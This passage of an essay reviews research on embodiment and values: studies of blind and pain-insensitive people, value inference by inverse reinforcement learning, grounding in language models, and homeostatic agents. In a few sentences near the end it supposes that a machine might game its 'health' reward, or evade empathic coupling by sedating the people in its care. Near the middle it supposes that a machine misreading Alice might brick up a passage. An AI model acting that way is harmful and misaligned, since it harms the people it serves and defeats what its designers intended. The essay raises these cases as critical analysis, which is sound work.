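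Ten participants is very few, though, and two people can use the same part of the brain to think different things. *Social cognition in the blind brain* (Arioli, Ricciardi and Cattaneo, 2020) pooled 17 studies of 212 people who were born blind or lost their sight early. Hearing or touching signs of other people activated much the same brain network as in sighted people, but more on the left side. Arioli and colleagues think blind people probably use partly different methods to understand others.

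The difference is clearer in children. In *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether children aged 7 to 10 understood that other people can hold false beliefs. The 23 totally blind children scored lower than the 60 sighted children, and the 33 with some remaining sight scored in between. The size of the gap depended on the children's verbal ability. Since blind adults usually understand others about as well as sighted adults, language probably helps blind children catch up.

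Few researchers have studied blind people's moral judgements directly. *Moral and cognitive reasoning features in congenitally blind children* (Markoulis, 1988) compared blind children aged 6 to 12 with sighted children of similar backgrounds. The blind children's moral reasoning developed more slowly overall, but their ideas about punishment and fair shares developed in the same way. In *Direct reciprocity and reputation shape trust decisions* (2024), blind and sighted adults decided how much money to invest with partners who might not reciprocate. A bad first impression discouraged blind people more, but after repeated rounds both groups invested about the same amount on average.

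These results give no sign of different values, but neither study was a strong test. How much someone invests with a stranger depends largely on whether they expect to get the money back. Nobody in these studies had to give up anything for someone who could offer nothing in return.

### People who cannot feel pain

Some people are born with a rare inherited condition that keeps them from feeling physical pain, so they may break a bone without noticing. If caring about others' pain requires having felt it, these people would be indifferent when someone else gets hurt.

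The neurologist Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues tested this twice. In the first study, *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), they asked patients to rate other people's pain. The patients gave injuries described in words the same ratings as other people did, and were about as likely to see pain in a face. But when they watched videos of injuries in which the victim did not visibly or audibly react, they gave lower and more varied ratings and found the videos less upsetting.

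Among patients who could not feel pain, those who scored higher on emotional empathy rated other people's pain higher. Empathy made no such difference among people who could feel pain. Almost anyone who has shut a finger in a door knows how much it hurts, even if they care little about the victim. The patients have to work it out, and those who are more moved by other people's feelings may try harder or do it better.

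In the second study, Danziger's team scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 other people as they watched injuries and pained faces. Jarrett (2009) reports in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* that two brain areas linked to pain, the insula and the mid-cingulate cortex, became active in both groups, although the researchers had expected a large difference. They suggested that these areas respond to how upsetting a sight is, and that the patients may have drawn on their experience of other kinds of suffering, such as grief or rejection. Empathy scores were correlated with activity in areas that people use to take another's perspective, but only in the patients, whose empathy Danziger described to Science News as "far from automatic."

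The scans show that people can react to a kind of pain they have never had. They can't show that the two groups reacted equally strongly, because a study with 13 people in each group would miss a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, usually considered large, about half the time.

Evidence from people who can feel pain is mixed. Ruetgen et al. (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, concluded from experiments with a fake painkiller that empathy for pain is grounded in one's own pain. But in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, a fake painkilling gel on the right hands of 45 people did not reduce their empathy for others' injured right hands. People who feel pain in their own bodies when they see someone hurt, almost the opposite condition to that of Danziger's patients, seem somewhat more willing than others to help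 a stranger. However, *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* found that lasting pain made people less inclined to respond helpfully to others.

Feeling pain therefore probably helps people notice and respond to pain in others, but it isn't necessary for caring about it. This counts against any version of the first view that says people can value only what they have felt themselves. However, the patients had felt grief, fear and disappointment, so they knew what it was like to want something to stop. Their cases don't show whether a mind that had never suffered at all would care.

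### Left-handers and the good side

Handedness is a much smaller difference, but researchers can study it in many people and can change it temporarily. In a 2009 study, the psychologist Daniel Casasanto told participants about Bob, a cartoon character who loves zebras and hates pandas, or the reverse. Participants had to put the good animal in a box on one side of Bob and the bad animal in a box on the other. Right-handers tended to put the good animal on the right, and left-handers on the left.

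Yamada, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Where the ‘bad’ and the ‘good’ go*, repeated this experiment with 2,222 people in 12 countries.

| | Good animal on the left | Good animal on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Left-handers (154) | 90 (58%) | 64 (42%) |
| Right-handers (2,068) | 810 (39%) | 1,258 (61%) |

Among right-handers, 1,258 chose the right and 810 chose the left, so the odds of choosing the right were 1.55. Among left-handers, 64 chose the right and 90 chose the left, so the odds were 0.71. The odds were therefore about 2.2 times as high for right-handers. The effect is real but modest, since about four in ten people in each group chose the side of their weaker hand.

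The same bias appears in more practical choices. According to *Specific to Whose Body?*, when two job applicants or two products appear side by side, right-handers tend to prefer the one on the right and left-handers the one on the left, even if they answer aloud. Culture can't easily explain this, because left-handers also grow up with expressions that favor the right, such as "right-hand man" and "two left feet."

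*Spatial metaphors and the design of everyday things* suggests that the preference arises because people tend to like what they can do easily, and everyone handles things more easily on one side. If so, changing which hand works better should change the preference. Casasanto and Evangelia Chrysikou tested this in 2011. Right-handers who had lost the use of their right hand after a stroke tended to place the good animal on the left. So did healthy right-handers who had just spent about twelve minutes arranging dominoes with a bulky glove on their right hand. Yamada and colleagues did not repeat the glove experiment, so that result is less secure.

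If the finding holds up, it is the clearest case here of a body causing a change in evaluation, but the change is shallow. A left-handed manager still wants a good employee, as a right-handed manager does, and the side an applicant sits on matters most when she can't see much difference between the applicants. *Space-valence mapping of social concepts* describes experiments in which people responded faster to positive words with their better hand when they had to say whether words were positive or negative, but not when they had to say whether something was a word at all. Since the preference depends on the task, and wearing a glove can reverse it in minutes, it is probably not something a person wants for its own sake.

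### Does disgust make people judge more harshly?

Disgust helps people avoid things that might infect them. If it also shaped their moral judgements, a mind that couldn't fall ill might end up with a different morality. *Effects of Core Disgust and Moral Disgust on Moral Judgment* describes the "amplification hypothesis" that feeling disgusted makes wrong acts seem more wrong. Early experiments appeared to support it, and psychologists widely cited them as evidence that morality depends on the body.

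Later evidence has weakened the hypothesis. *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* reports that some attempts to reproduce the effect failed. A meta-analysis of many experiments found a small effect on average, but the researchers could not distinguish it from zero after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

Other unpleasant feelings may make moral judgements harsher at least as much as disgust does. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had people judge offences while holding one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or water at room temperature. Those with a hand in ice water were the harshest. In a second experiment, people with a hand in the vomit recommended harsher punishment for offences against purity than for other offences, so disgust may still affect judgements about purity in particular.

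People also call things disgusting when they are mostly angry about them. Kayyal, Pochedly and colleagues (2015), in *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, asked 400 people about 40 scenarios. Controlling for anger, they found a correlation of only 0.22 between disgust and immorality, so disgust explained about 5% of the remaining variation. In a second study with 90 people, scenarios rarely provoked disgust unless they hinted at something infectious, such as blood.

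We should therefore drop the claim that passing disgust makes people noticeably stricter. But everyone in these experiments had felt disgust since childhood, and the researchers changed its strength for only a few minutes. A species that had never felt disgust might still have quite different rules about food, sex and corpses.

### What one missing sense cannot show

People usually have several ways of finding out the same thing, so losing one can make little difference. We therefore can't infer from studies of people who lack one sense what would happen to a mind that had none of those ways. Suppose a child has five ways of learning that a friend is upset, such as the friend's face, voice and words, and each works 60% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. If the child is blind and loses one of the five, the chance is 1 − 0.4⁴, or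 97%, a drop too small for most studies to detect, but if the child has none of the five, the chance is zero.

Language is an especially powerful substitute for a missing sense, but it works partly because other people have that sense. The woman who could define "dazzle" lived among people who had been dazzled. In a community where everyone had been born blind, nobody could have taught her the word. Danziger's patients likewise learned about pain from people who could feel it. Minds that all lacked a sense and talked mainly to one another might end up much further from us than any one blind person does.

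Shared biology may also compensate for a missing sense. MIT News reported in 2009 that it was still unknown whether genes or experience, such as language, determine how the brain areas for understanding others develop. Bedny and Saxe expect that people's concepts would change if they lacked a more basic kind of experience, for example if they grew up without objects or actions. They think losing one sense leaves this more abstract experience largely intact.

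Most of these studies measured what people know, how their brains respond or how they rate a scene. A better test of values would measure what people give up for others. Researchers could give money to people who can't feel pain and to a comparison group, then let both groups spend some of it to spare a stranger from painful heat. In some rounds, participants would see only the stranger's hand on a heater and could pay a small fee to be told how much it hurt. In others, they would be told for free. In a third set of rounds, they could pay to spare the stranger from being left out of a group game.

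If the patients' condition only hides other people's pain from them, they should spend less than other people to prevent it when they see only the hand, but just as much once they hear how much it hurts. They should also be willing to pay to find out, like the agent in the food example that cared about harm and wanted a detector. If the condition changes what they care about, they should spend less to prevent physical pain even when they know about it, seldom pay to find out, and still spend as much as other people to prevent loneliness.

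Researchers would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Pain insensitivity is so rare that they would have to recruit in many countries and might still not find enough people. They could recruit enough blind people more easily, and compare how much blind and sighted people give to eye surgery and to hearing aids for strangers.

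Studying deaf children could help separate the effect of a missing sense from the effect of language. Deaf children with deaf parents often learn sign language from birth, while some with hearing parents go for years without a language they can fully use. If the two groups differed in how much they gave up for others, deafness could not be the reason, though their family lives might be. Both groups would still have human bodies and human ancestors, so researchers would have to study minds that have neither to find out how much those matter.

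## Can a learner with different concepts work out what people value?

A machine has neither a human body nor human ancestors, but it can watch people, and what they do is evidence of what they want. Learning what people want would not make a machine care about it, just as a con artist can know what people want without caring about it. But developers could build a machine to pursue whatever it infers people want, and if it inferred wrongly, it would pursue the wrong goal.

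### Working backwards from choices

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes a person's behaviour and looks for the reward function that best explains it. A reward function is a rule for how much each outcome is worth to the person. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, using rewards to learn how to behave. If someone always avoids spinach at home, an inverse reinforcement learning program may infer that they dislike it and predict that they won't order it in a restaurant. A program that only copied what the person did at home would have less basis for predicting what they would order.

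The learner needs some assumption about how wants lead to actions. People don't always choose the best option, so the usual assumption is that they choose better options more often:

P(*a*) = exp(*β* × Q(*a*)) / Σ exp(*β* × Q(*b*))

P(*a*) is the chance that the person takes action *a*, and Q(*a*) is how good that action would be for them, including its later results. The sum covers every action *b* they could take. The number *β* measures how reliably they choose well. At *β* = 0, they choose at random. At *β* = 1, they choose the better of two options 73% of the time if it is better by 1, and 98% if it is better by 4.

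Bayes' rule then turns a prediction about behaviour into a conclusion about the reward function R:

P(R given the behaviour) ∝ P(the behaviour given R) × P(R)

The last term is how plausible R seemed before the learner saw anything, and the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

### A shortcut Alice doesn't know about

Suppose Alice walks to a café every morning across a grid of squares. A building with an open passage through it stands in the way. The café is four steps away through the passage, or eight if she goes around (two up, four across and two down). Each step lowers her reward by 1. She goes around because she thinks the passage is locked.

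A learner that knows the passage is open, and assumes Alice knows too, considers two possibilities. Either she doesn't mind the passage, or she dislikes it enough that using it costs her an extra 6. The learner starts with a 10% probability of dislike and takes *β* to be 1. If Alice didn't mind the passage, she would take the detour only 1.8% of the time. If she disliked it, the passage would cost her 10 and the detour 8, so she would take the detour 88% of the time. One detour therefore raises the probability of dislike from 10% to 84%, and a second raises it above 99%, so a machine built to please Alice might brick up the passage.

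A second learner also considers that Alice may not know the passage is open, and gives this a 50% chance. If she doesn't know, she will take the detour every time, whether or not she would prefer the passage.

| What is true of Alice | Probability before | Chance of a detour | Probability after one detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows, doesn't mind it | 45% | 1.8% | 1% |
| Doesn't know, wouldn't mind it | 45% | 100% | 82% |
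| Knows, dislikes it | 5% | 88% | 8% |
| Doesn't know, would dislike it | 5% | 100% | 9% |

This learner ends up with a 17% probability that Alice dislikes the passage, and thinks she probably doesn't know about it. Watching the same walk again would hardly change these estimates. It would learn much more by telling her that the passage is open and seeing which way she went the next day.

### Inferring concepts and values together

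Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) studied this problem with mazes in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. They use the word "construal" for the simplified picture of a situation that a person uses to plan. Their learner infers the construal and the reward function together, as the second learner did with Alice.

The mazes contained a pink goal, a yellow goal and some large blue blocks. Parts of some blocks were a lighter blue, and a person could walk through these "notches". The researchers simulated four walkers. Each preferred either pink or yellow, and either understood the notches or treated every block as solid. Each walked through three mazes.

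The hard case was the walker who preferred pink but didn't understand notches. Without that understanding, the walker could reach pink in only one maze, and so went to pink once and yellow twice. A standard learner, which assumed that the walker understood notches, confidently concluded that yellow was the favourite. The learner that inferred both the walker's preference and whether it understood notches correctly concluded that pink was the favourite. When the walkers did understand notches, the two learners did about equally well.

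One hundred people then watched the same paths and answered the same questions. At least 98% of them identified the favourite goal in each of the three easier cases, and 70% did in the hard one. Their answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint learner's and at 0.757 with the standard learner's, although each correlation rests on only four cases.

People knew from the instructions that some walkers might not notice the notches. The joint learner had a similar advantage, because its designers had given it the two possible construals. On a real street, a person might overlook countless things, and Rane and colleagues accept that a simple hard-coded list would not be enough. Still, the experiment shows that a learner can go badly wrong by assuming that everyone sees what it sees.

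They also give a limit on how much a learner can lose by ignoring construals. This limit grows with the mismatch between the person's picture of the situation and the real one, and with γ / (1 − γ)², where γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to this step's. That factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so the limit is much higher when rewards far in the future matter.

### When the learner sees less than the person

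The learner in the mazes didn't need to share the walker's picture of the maze, because it could represent everything the walker could. But a machine that perceives the world differently may lack a distinction that the person is using.

Suppose a colour-blind robot watches a man choose strawberries. He always takes the red ones, but the red and green ones look the same to the robot. His choices seem random, so the robot concludes that he doesn't care which he gets, and brings him unripe fruit. Unlike the learner that misread Alice, it can't fix the mistake by considering more explanations, because none of its explanations involves colour. But if a second shopper were offered the same berries and picked the same ones, the robot could infer that both were responding to something it couldn't see.

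Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue more broadly in *Concept Alignment* (2024) that people and machines need shared concepts before they can share values. They mention a program that learned to apply the word "wolf" to pictures with snow in the background. They also describe a young child who confuses the volume of juice with its height in the glass. The child and an adult may struggle to agree on fair shares, even if both want everyone to have the same amount.

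The juice example supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. An adult can understand the child's mistake without making it, and so work out that the child wants more juice, not a taller glass. So a learner needs concepts rich enough to describe how people see things, but it can use quite different ones for its own purposes.

### What language models pick up from text

Text might give a machine many of the distinctions it can't sense. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, using about 4,442 words that thousands of people had already rated. Some ratings covered general qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting a word's meaning is. Others covered the senses, such as how much we experience a flower by smelling it, or movement, such as how much we experience it with our hands or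 torso. They gave four language models the same instructions as the human raters.

They then tested whether each model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. In 16 of 28 comparisons on general qualities, the model showed no sign of doing worse, but this was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. All six of those results on the senses and movement came from GPT-4, which had learned from images as well as text.

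To see what training on images had changed, Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the text-only GPT-3.5. GPT-4 had improved most on the qualities that people's ratings link to vision, such as how easy a thing is to picture. How strongly a quality was linked to vision explained 70% of the variation in improvement between these two models, and 26% between Google's Gemini and the older, text-only PaLM. This fits the idea that senses shape concepts, but the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to images.

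Movement may have been hardest because people rarely write down how their torso moves when they pick a flower. Text is better at conveying habits of thought that affect how people write. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models how similar pairs of years were. The larger models tended to treat years as more alike the further they were from about 2025, much as distant things look closer together to us. The researchers found a similar pattern in how independent models represented years, and they think it came from the training text.

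Newer models understand human concepts better when asked directly, but don't always use that understanding. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model listed four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract words, such as "justice", and the answers were sorted into senses and movement, feelings, social life and word associations. No model's pattern of answers had a correlation above 0.38 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.97 or so between two groups of people. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and larger models did no better.

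When the researchers instead asked for ratings of words on scales like the ones above, the best models came within about 0.1 of the human level, and larger models did better. So the models could rate a word as involving feelings, but they seldom mentioned feelings when they answered freely. The models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested likewise seemed to understand values but seldom used them to explain a user's choices. The models' lists were also more like one another's than like people's, perhaps because the models had similar training. Agreement among models is therefore not enough to support the Platonic representation hypothesis.

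Listing four associations is a narrow test. A model whose associations differ from a person's might still give excellent advice about a betrayal. The result matters more for a machine that has to notice, without being told, that someone's feelings are at stake.

### Do human-like concepts help a machine learn values?

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested this directly. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People scored each action's morality from 0 to 100 and judged how similar the actions were to one another.

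The learner began with a fixed set of similarities between the actions, taken from a language model. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of ten actions and received a score close to the one people had given that action. It practised on 25 of the actions, then the researchers tested it on the other 25 with no further learning.

The learner uses similarity to guess the score of an action it hasn't tried. Suppose it knows that stealing sweets scores 10 and returning a lost wallet scores 90, and it is considering taking a stranger's coat from a restaurant. In a simple version of the method, the guess is an average of the known scores, weighted by similarity. If the learner finds taking the coat mostly like stealing sweets, with weights of 0.8 for the sweets and 0.2 for the wallet, it guesses 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 90 = 26. If it groups actions by the objects involved, a coat may seem more like a wallet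 than like sweets. With weights of 0.3 for the sweets and 0.7 for the wallet, it guesses 66 and takes the coat.

Wynn and colleagues compared similarities from 20 language models. The more closely a model's similarities matched people's, the better the learner scored and the fewer immoral actions it took, both during practice and in the test. The same was broadly true when people scored the actions for other qualities, including honesty and fairness. The exception was difficulty, where human-like similarities didn't reliably help with new actions. The researchers suspect this is because difficulty depends too much on who is doing the action.

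Language models with more human-like similarities might simply be better models, so the researchers also ran more than 2,300 simulations in which they gradually corrupted a perfect set of similarities and changed nothing else. The learner got steadily worse, and past a certain point it would have done better to ignore similarity altogether. So a learner with strange enough concepts may do worse than one with none. In another check, the researchers rewarded the learner for the number of characters in each description, and human-like similarities were no longer the best choice, which indicates that they help with human values in particular.

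This is the best evidence here that a machine's concepts affect how well it learns values, though it covers only 50 actions and the opinions of English-speaking internet users in the United States. The experiment also made the task easier in an important way, because people told the learner how good each action was and it never had to work that out from what they did.

### Values or mistakes?

Even a learner with perfectly human concepts might not be able to tell what someone values from behavior alone. Suppose a man loses to his daughter at chess every Sunday. He may want to win but play badly, or he may be a good player who wants her to win. The games may fit both explanations.

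*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that this problem is completely general. It divides a person into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. This holds even if the learner knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data can't solve the problem. And if the learner assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, it can't rule out that its actions fall short of what the person wants by at least half the largest possible amount.

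Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation, and find that it favours some absurd ones:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to act this way.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
- The person hates everything they do and is perfectly bad at getting what they want.

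Each of these needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines. A sensible explanation also has to predict the behaviour, and it must identify which parts are mistakes and how large they are. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes how much people will pay for something, and this irrelevant influence seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation would have to include many details like that. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it, because nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation.

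Simplicity also can't separate a set of values from its exact opposite. In the formula used for Alice, reversing the sign of *β* and of every Q leaves each product *β* × Q unchanged, and so every probability stays the same. Someone who likes short walks and usually chooses well would behave exactly like someone who likes long walks and usually chooses badly.

Armstrong and Mindermann give the usual reply, that the learner needs extra assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong. They call these "normative assumptions". One is that *β* is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what is better for them. Another was the guess that Alice had only a 10% chance of disliking the passage. People must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about one another's motives and mistakes.

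The result therefore rules out learning values from behaviour alone, but not from behaviour combined with assumptions about people. A machine unlike us would need a source for the assumptions we take for granted, and human writing is an obvious one, because novels, court records and advice columns are full of judgements about what people really wanted. The machine would still have to assume that these judgements are mostly right. Speaking is also behaviour, so "I hate long walks" is evidence about a person's wants only if we assume that people usually mean what they say.

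### Asking the body

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks a learner that relied on what people say and choose would still miss a lot. In 2022 he argued that researchers try to align AI with people's brains and neglect the rest of their bodies. The body keeps its temperature and blood sugar within limits and fights off early cancers, mostly without the brain noticing. Miller regards these as values that evolution has built into the body. A machine can't learn them by asking, so he thinks it would have to learn them from biology and medicine.

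One of his examples is a robot that trains with a jujitsu fighter. She tells it to come at her as hard as it can, but she doesn't mean that literally. The robot needs to know how much force her elbow can take before it breaks, because she couldn't say. In a harder case, a girl with anorexia whose heart is close to failing says she shouldn't eat today.

The main objection is that a liver doesn't want anything. Miller compares the body's goals with those of a thermostat, but switching off a thermostat doesn't wrong it. The fighter's elbow matters because she needs it and an injury would hurt her, so the robot is missing a fact about her body, not a separate set of values. Miller accepts that a dying patient in severe pain may want doctors to stop treatment even though the body is still working to stay alive, and that an AI might be wise to respect this. Something other than the body's goals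 must therefore determine which goals matter.

His practical point holds despite the objection. The weak results on movement suggest that a machine that learns about people mainly from their words will miss a good deal about their bodies. Someone who cared about the fighter could still break her arm if they didn't know how elbows work.

### Starting from evolution

Roger Dearnaley, who describes himself as a scientist and engineer, proposes that machines should start from evolutionary psychology, which explains minds and behaviour as products of natural selection. He would define human values as the preferences about outcomes that people evolved to have, including the moral feelings that help them live together. A machine could then investigate human values as a scientific question, without first settling what is truly good.

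Evolutionary theory could supply some of the assumptions that behaviour can't. It predicts that people will want food, safety and healthy children, which makes Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations look unlikely. It also predicts some of people's mistakes. A craving for sugar helped our ancestors when sugar was scarce, but it can make people ill when sugar is plentiful. A learner that knew this would be less likely to conclude that people want diabetes. Dearnaley admits that the field is far from ready, and that many of its hypotheses are plausible stories that are hard to test.

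The main objection is that evolution gave people bad motives along with good ones. In a discussion of the proposal, one critic pointed out that people evolved loyalty to their own tribe and a desire for dominance, and that concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development. A machine that faithfully adopted our evolved values might favour one nation over the rest.

Dearnaley replies that treating the whole species as one tribe makes sense in a crowded world with nuclear weapons, and that people evolved the ability to reflect on their instincts and overrule them. But people can also use that ability to plan a war. To say which instincts they should overrule, we need a standard that evolution doesn't provide. The same difficulty arises when a person craves sugar. Dearnaley says evolutionary psychology doesn't really settle whether a machine should respect the craving or the person's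 health. He would have the machine discuss with people what they would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wished to be.

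## Would a body with needs make a machine care about others?

Even a machine that worked out exactly what people want would need a reason to act on it. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, suggest that machines lack such reasons because they have nothing at stake. Engineers often treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Man and Damasio ask whose goals those are. Nothing bad happens to a chess program when it loses. An animal has to keep its temperature, water and blood sugar within limits or it will die. Biologists call this regulation homeostasis, and feelings such as hunger reflect how well it is going. Man and Damasio propose building machines that regulate themselves in a similar way, so that they might care about what they do.

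Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes how a robot with a soft skin full of sensors could detect a cut and start to repair it, whereas a paper cut would not harm a metal robot. Man and Damasio expect that a robot concerned with its own survival would discover basic goals and values for itself, but they do not expect this concern to make it kind. They think it would be safe if it also had empathy, through "an obligatory link between its feelings and those of others", which someone would have to build.

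Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) warn that machines that only recognise and imitate emotions may behave like sociopaths. Damasio told Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, that an empathic AI would have to behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". But human sociopaths get hungry and feel pain like everyone else, which is a reason to doubt that bodily needs alone would make a machine care about others.

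Crable describes one version of the idea, in which undesirable actions would destabilize variables that represent the machine's health and good actions would stabilize them. But developers would be deciding which actions counted as good, so the "health" variables would work as an ordinary reward. The machine might learn to please whoever controlled those variables.

### Which features of a body matter

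*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* describes two conditions of physical embodiment, using terms from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. First, the agent is part of the world it acts in, so events can change how it senses, thinks and moves. Second, the agent will drift into a state it can't recover from unless it keeps working to prevent this. A typical game-playing program may die thousands of times in training, but each time the game restarts and the program can sense and act as well as before.

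The paper suggests ways to put both conditions into a simulation. An agent's vision could blur as its energy ran down, its joints could wear out, and damage could scramble its decisions or erase its memories. It would also die permanently. The agent would try to keep its empowerment high over a long period, which would give it a reason to stay alive, since a dead agent can't influence anything.

The paper then gives two main reasons such an agent might care about others. One is that they can help it do things it couldn't do alone, so an agent that plans far ahead should want them healthy and capable. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, that reason would disappear once the agent could manage without them.

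The other, more original reason is that an agent which is part of the world has no fixed border between itself and everything else, so it may come to treat whatever it can reliably predict and coordinate with as part of itself. But if this depends on reliability, the agent might exclude newborn babies and confused old people, who need care most.

Experience of damage might also teach an agent caution. A smashed glass jar is much harder to restore than an opened one. The paper argues that an agent that had learned this from its own losses would avoid drastic actions. However, it might learn to protect only its own belongings.

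### Reward as relief

Researchers can already give simulated agents needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal's condition by quantities such as temperature and blood sugar, each with an ideal level, or set point. The animal's drive is its distance from those set points:

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

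Here hᵢ is the current level of one quantity and hᵢ* is its set point, while *n* and *m* control how steeply the drive rises. The reward for any event is the fall in drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

If there is only one quantity, and *n* = 2 and *m* = 1, the drive is the squared distance from the set point. For example, if the set point for energy is 100 and an agent is at 40, a meal of 20 units lowers its drive from 3,600 to 1,600, so the reward is 2,000. The same meal gives a reward of 400 to an agent at 80, and −400 to an agent already at 100, because it takes that agent past the set point.

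Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent which collects as much of this reward as it can will also keep itself as close as possible to its set points, provided it gives later rewards less weight. If a reward *t* steps away counts γᵗ as much as one now, all the rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change its starting drive, D₀, so it does best by keeping its drive low at every later step. If γ were 1, only the first and last drives would count, and the agent would have no reason to avoid nearly starving in between.

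An agent of this kind can also learn to act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin modelled an experiment in which animals received a warning signal before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the animals learned to counteract the drop, and when the signal came without the alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. The simulated agents learned to do the same.

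### When a hungry agent would share

Nothing in this reward concerns anyone else. Suppose an agent at 90 could give 20 units of energy to a partner at 40. Giving would take the agent down to 70 and raise its drive from 100 to 900, a cost of 800. The partner's drive would fall by 2,000, but the agent would gain nothing from that. It will share only if its designers add the partner's drive to its own, with some weight *w*:

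D(total) = D(self) + *w* × D(partner)

Giving is now worthwhile if 2,000*w* is more than 800, so *w* must be above 0.4. The threshold depends on how hungry each of them is.

| Giver's energy | Partner's energy | Rise in giver's drive | Fall in partner's drive | Sharing pays if *w* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40 | 800 | 2,000 | 0.40 |
| 90 | 60 | 800 | 1,200 | 0.67 |
| 90 | 80 | 800 | 400 | 2.00 |
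| 60 | 40 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1.00 |

With a weight of 0.5, the agent would share in only one of the cases, when its partner was starving and it was nearly full. In this formula, the agent's own needs always make it less willing to share. An agent with no needs would share at any weight above zero, so the generosity comes entirely from the coupling.

### Seeing hunger and sharing it

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) compared coupling with simply knowing how a partner is doing. They based their simplest simulation on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. Two agents each had either high or low energy, and an agent with high energy had a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step. Only one agent had food, and at each step it could eat or pass the food to its partner. The run ended if either agent stayed low for ten steps in a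 row.

The researchers trained four kinds of possessor. One responded only to its own energy, and another could also see its partner's. A third couldn't see its partner's energy, but its drive was coupled to its partner's with a weight of 0.5. The fourth could see its partner's energy and also had the coupled drive.

Possessors without coupling rarely passed food, even when they could see that their partner was hungry. Both kinds of coupled possessor learned to share, and kept both agents going much longer. If a coupled possessor couldn't see its partner's energy, it passed food very often, apparently as a precaution. If it could, it was more likely to pass food when its partner needed it.

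In a second simulation, the possessor had to carry food along a corridor. Yoshida and Man also ran a version in which it could see only its partner's "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on the partner's energy. It learned to read expressions by comparing its own expressions with its own energy. With this information but no coupling, runs averaged about 350 steps, while a partner that started at its set point and never ate would have lasted about 333. Runs averaged 2,147 steps with coupling alone and between 2,625 and 2,812 with both.

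In a third simulation, both agents could move around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. Again, they learned to help only when the researchers coupled the two agents' drives.

All these agents had needs, so needs alone did not produce care. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, had already concluded from the first version of these experiments that helping requires a motivation beyond an agent's own homeostasis. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment* cites that work as support. It also cites an experiment in which an agent gave up some freedom to let a pet move about. But that effect also depended on having the agent take the pet's states into account.

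The field is a weaker test of mutual dependence than it seems. Each agent had an accident about once in 2,000 steps, and the discount factor γ was 0.99, so a rescue 500 steps away counted for less than 1% as much as one now. A more patient agent might have learned to keep its partner alive in case it later needed rescuing itself, but it would have been helping only as a means to its own rescue.

The coupled agents also could not escape their partner's hunger except by feeding the partner. In the earlier example, with a weight of 0.5, the agent's total drive is 100 + 1,800 = 1,900. Feeding the partner lowers this to 1,700, for a reward of 200. If the agent could remove the partner's hunger from the sum by looking away, its drive would fall to 100, for a reward of 1,800. People sometimes do this when they cross the street to avoid a beggar. Man and Damasio's link is supposed to be obligatory,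 but a clever machine might get around it by sedating the people in its care so that they show no distress.

Yoshida and Man also gave both agents the same way of expressing hunger. A robot could not learn what a human grimace means by monitoring its own battery level. A more human body might help with that, but people who can't feel pain can still be moved by the pain of others. A body may therefore do more to help a machine understand people than to make it care about them.

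### Instincts and upbringing

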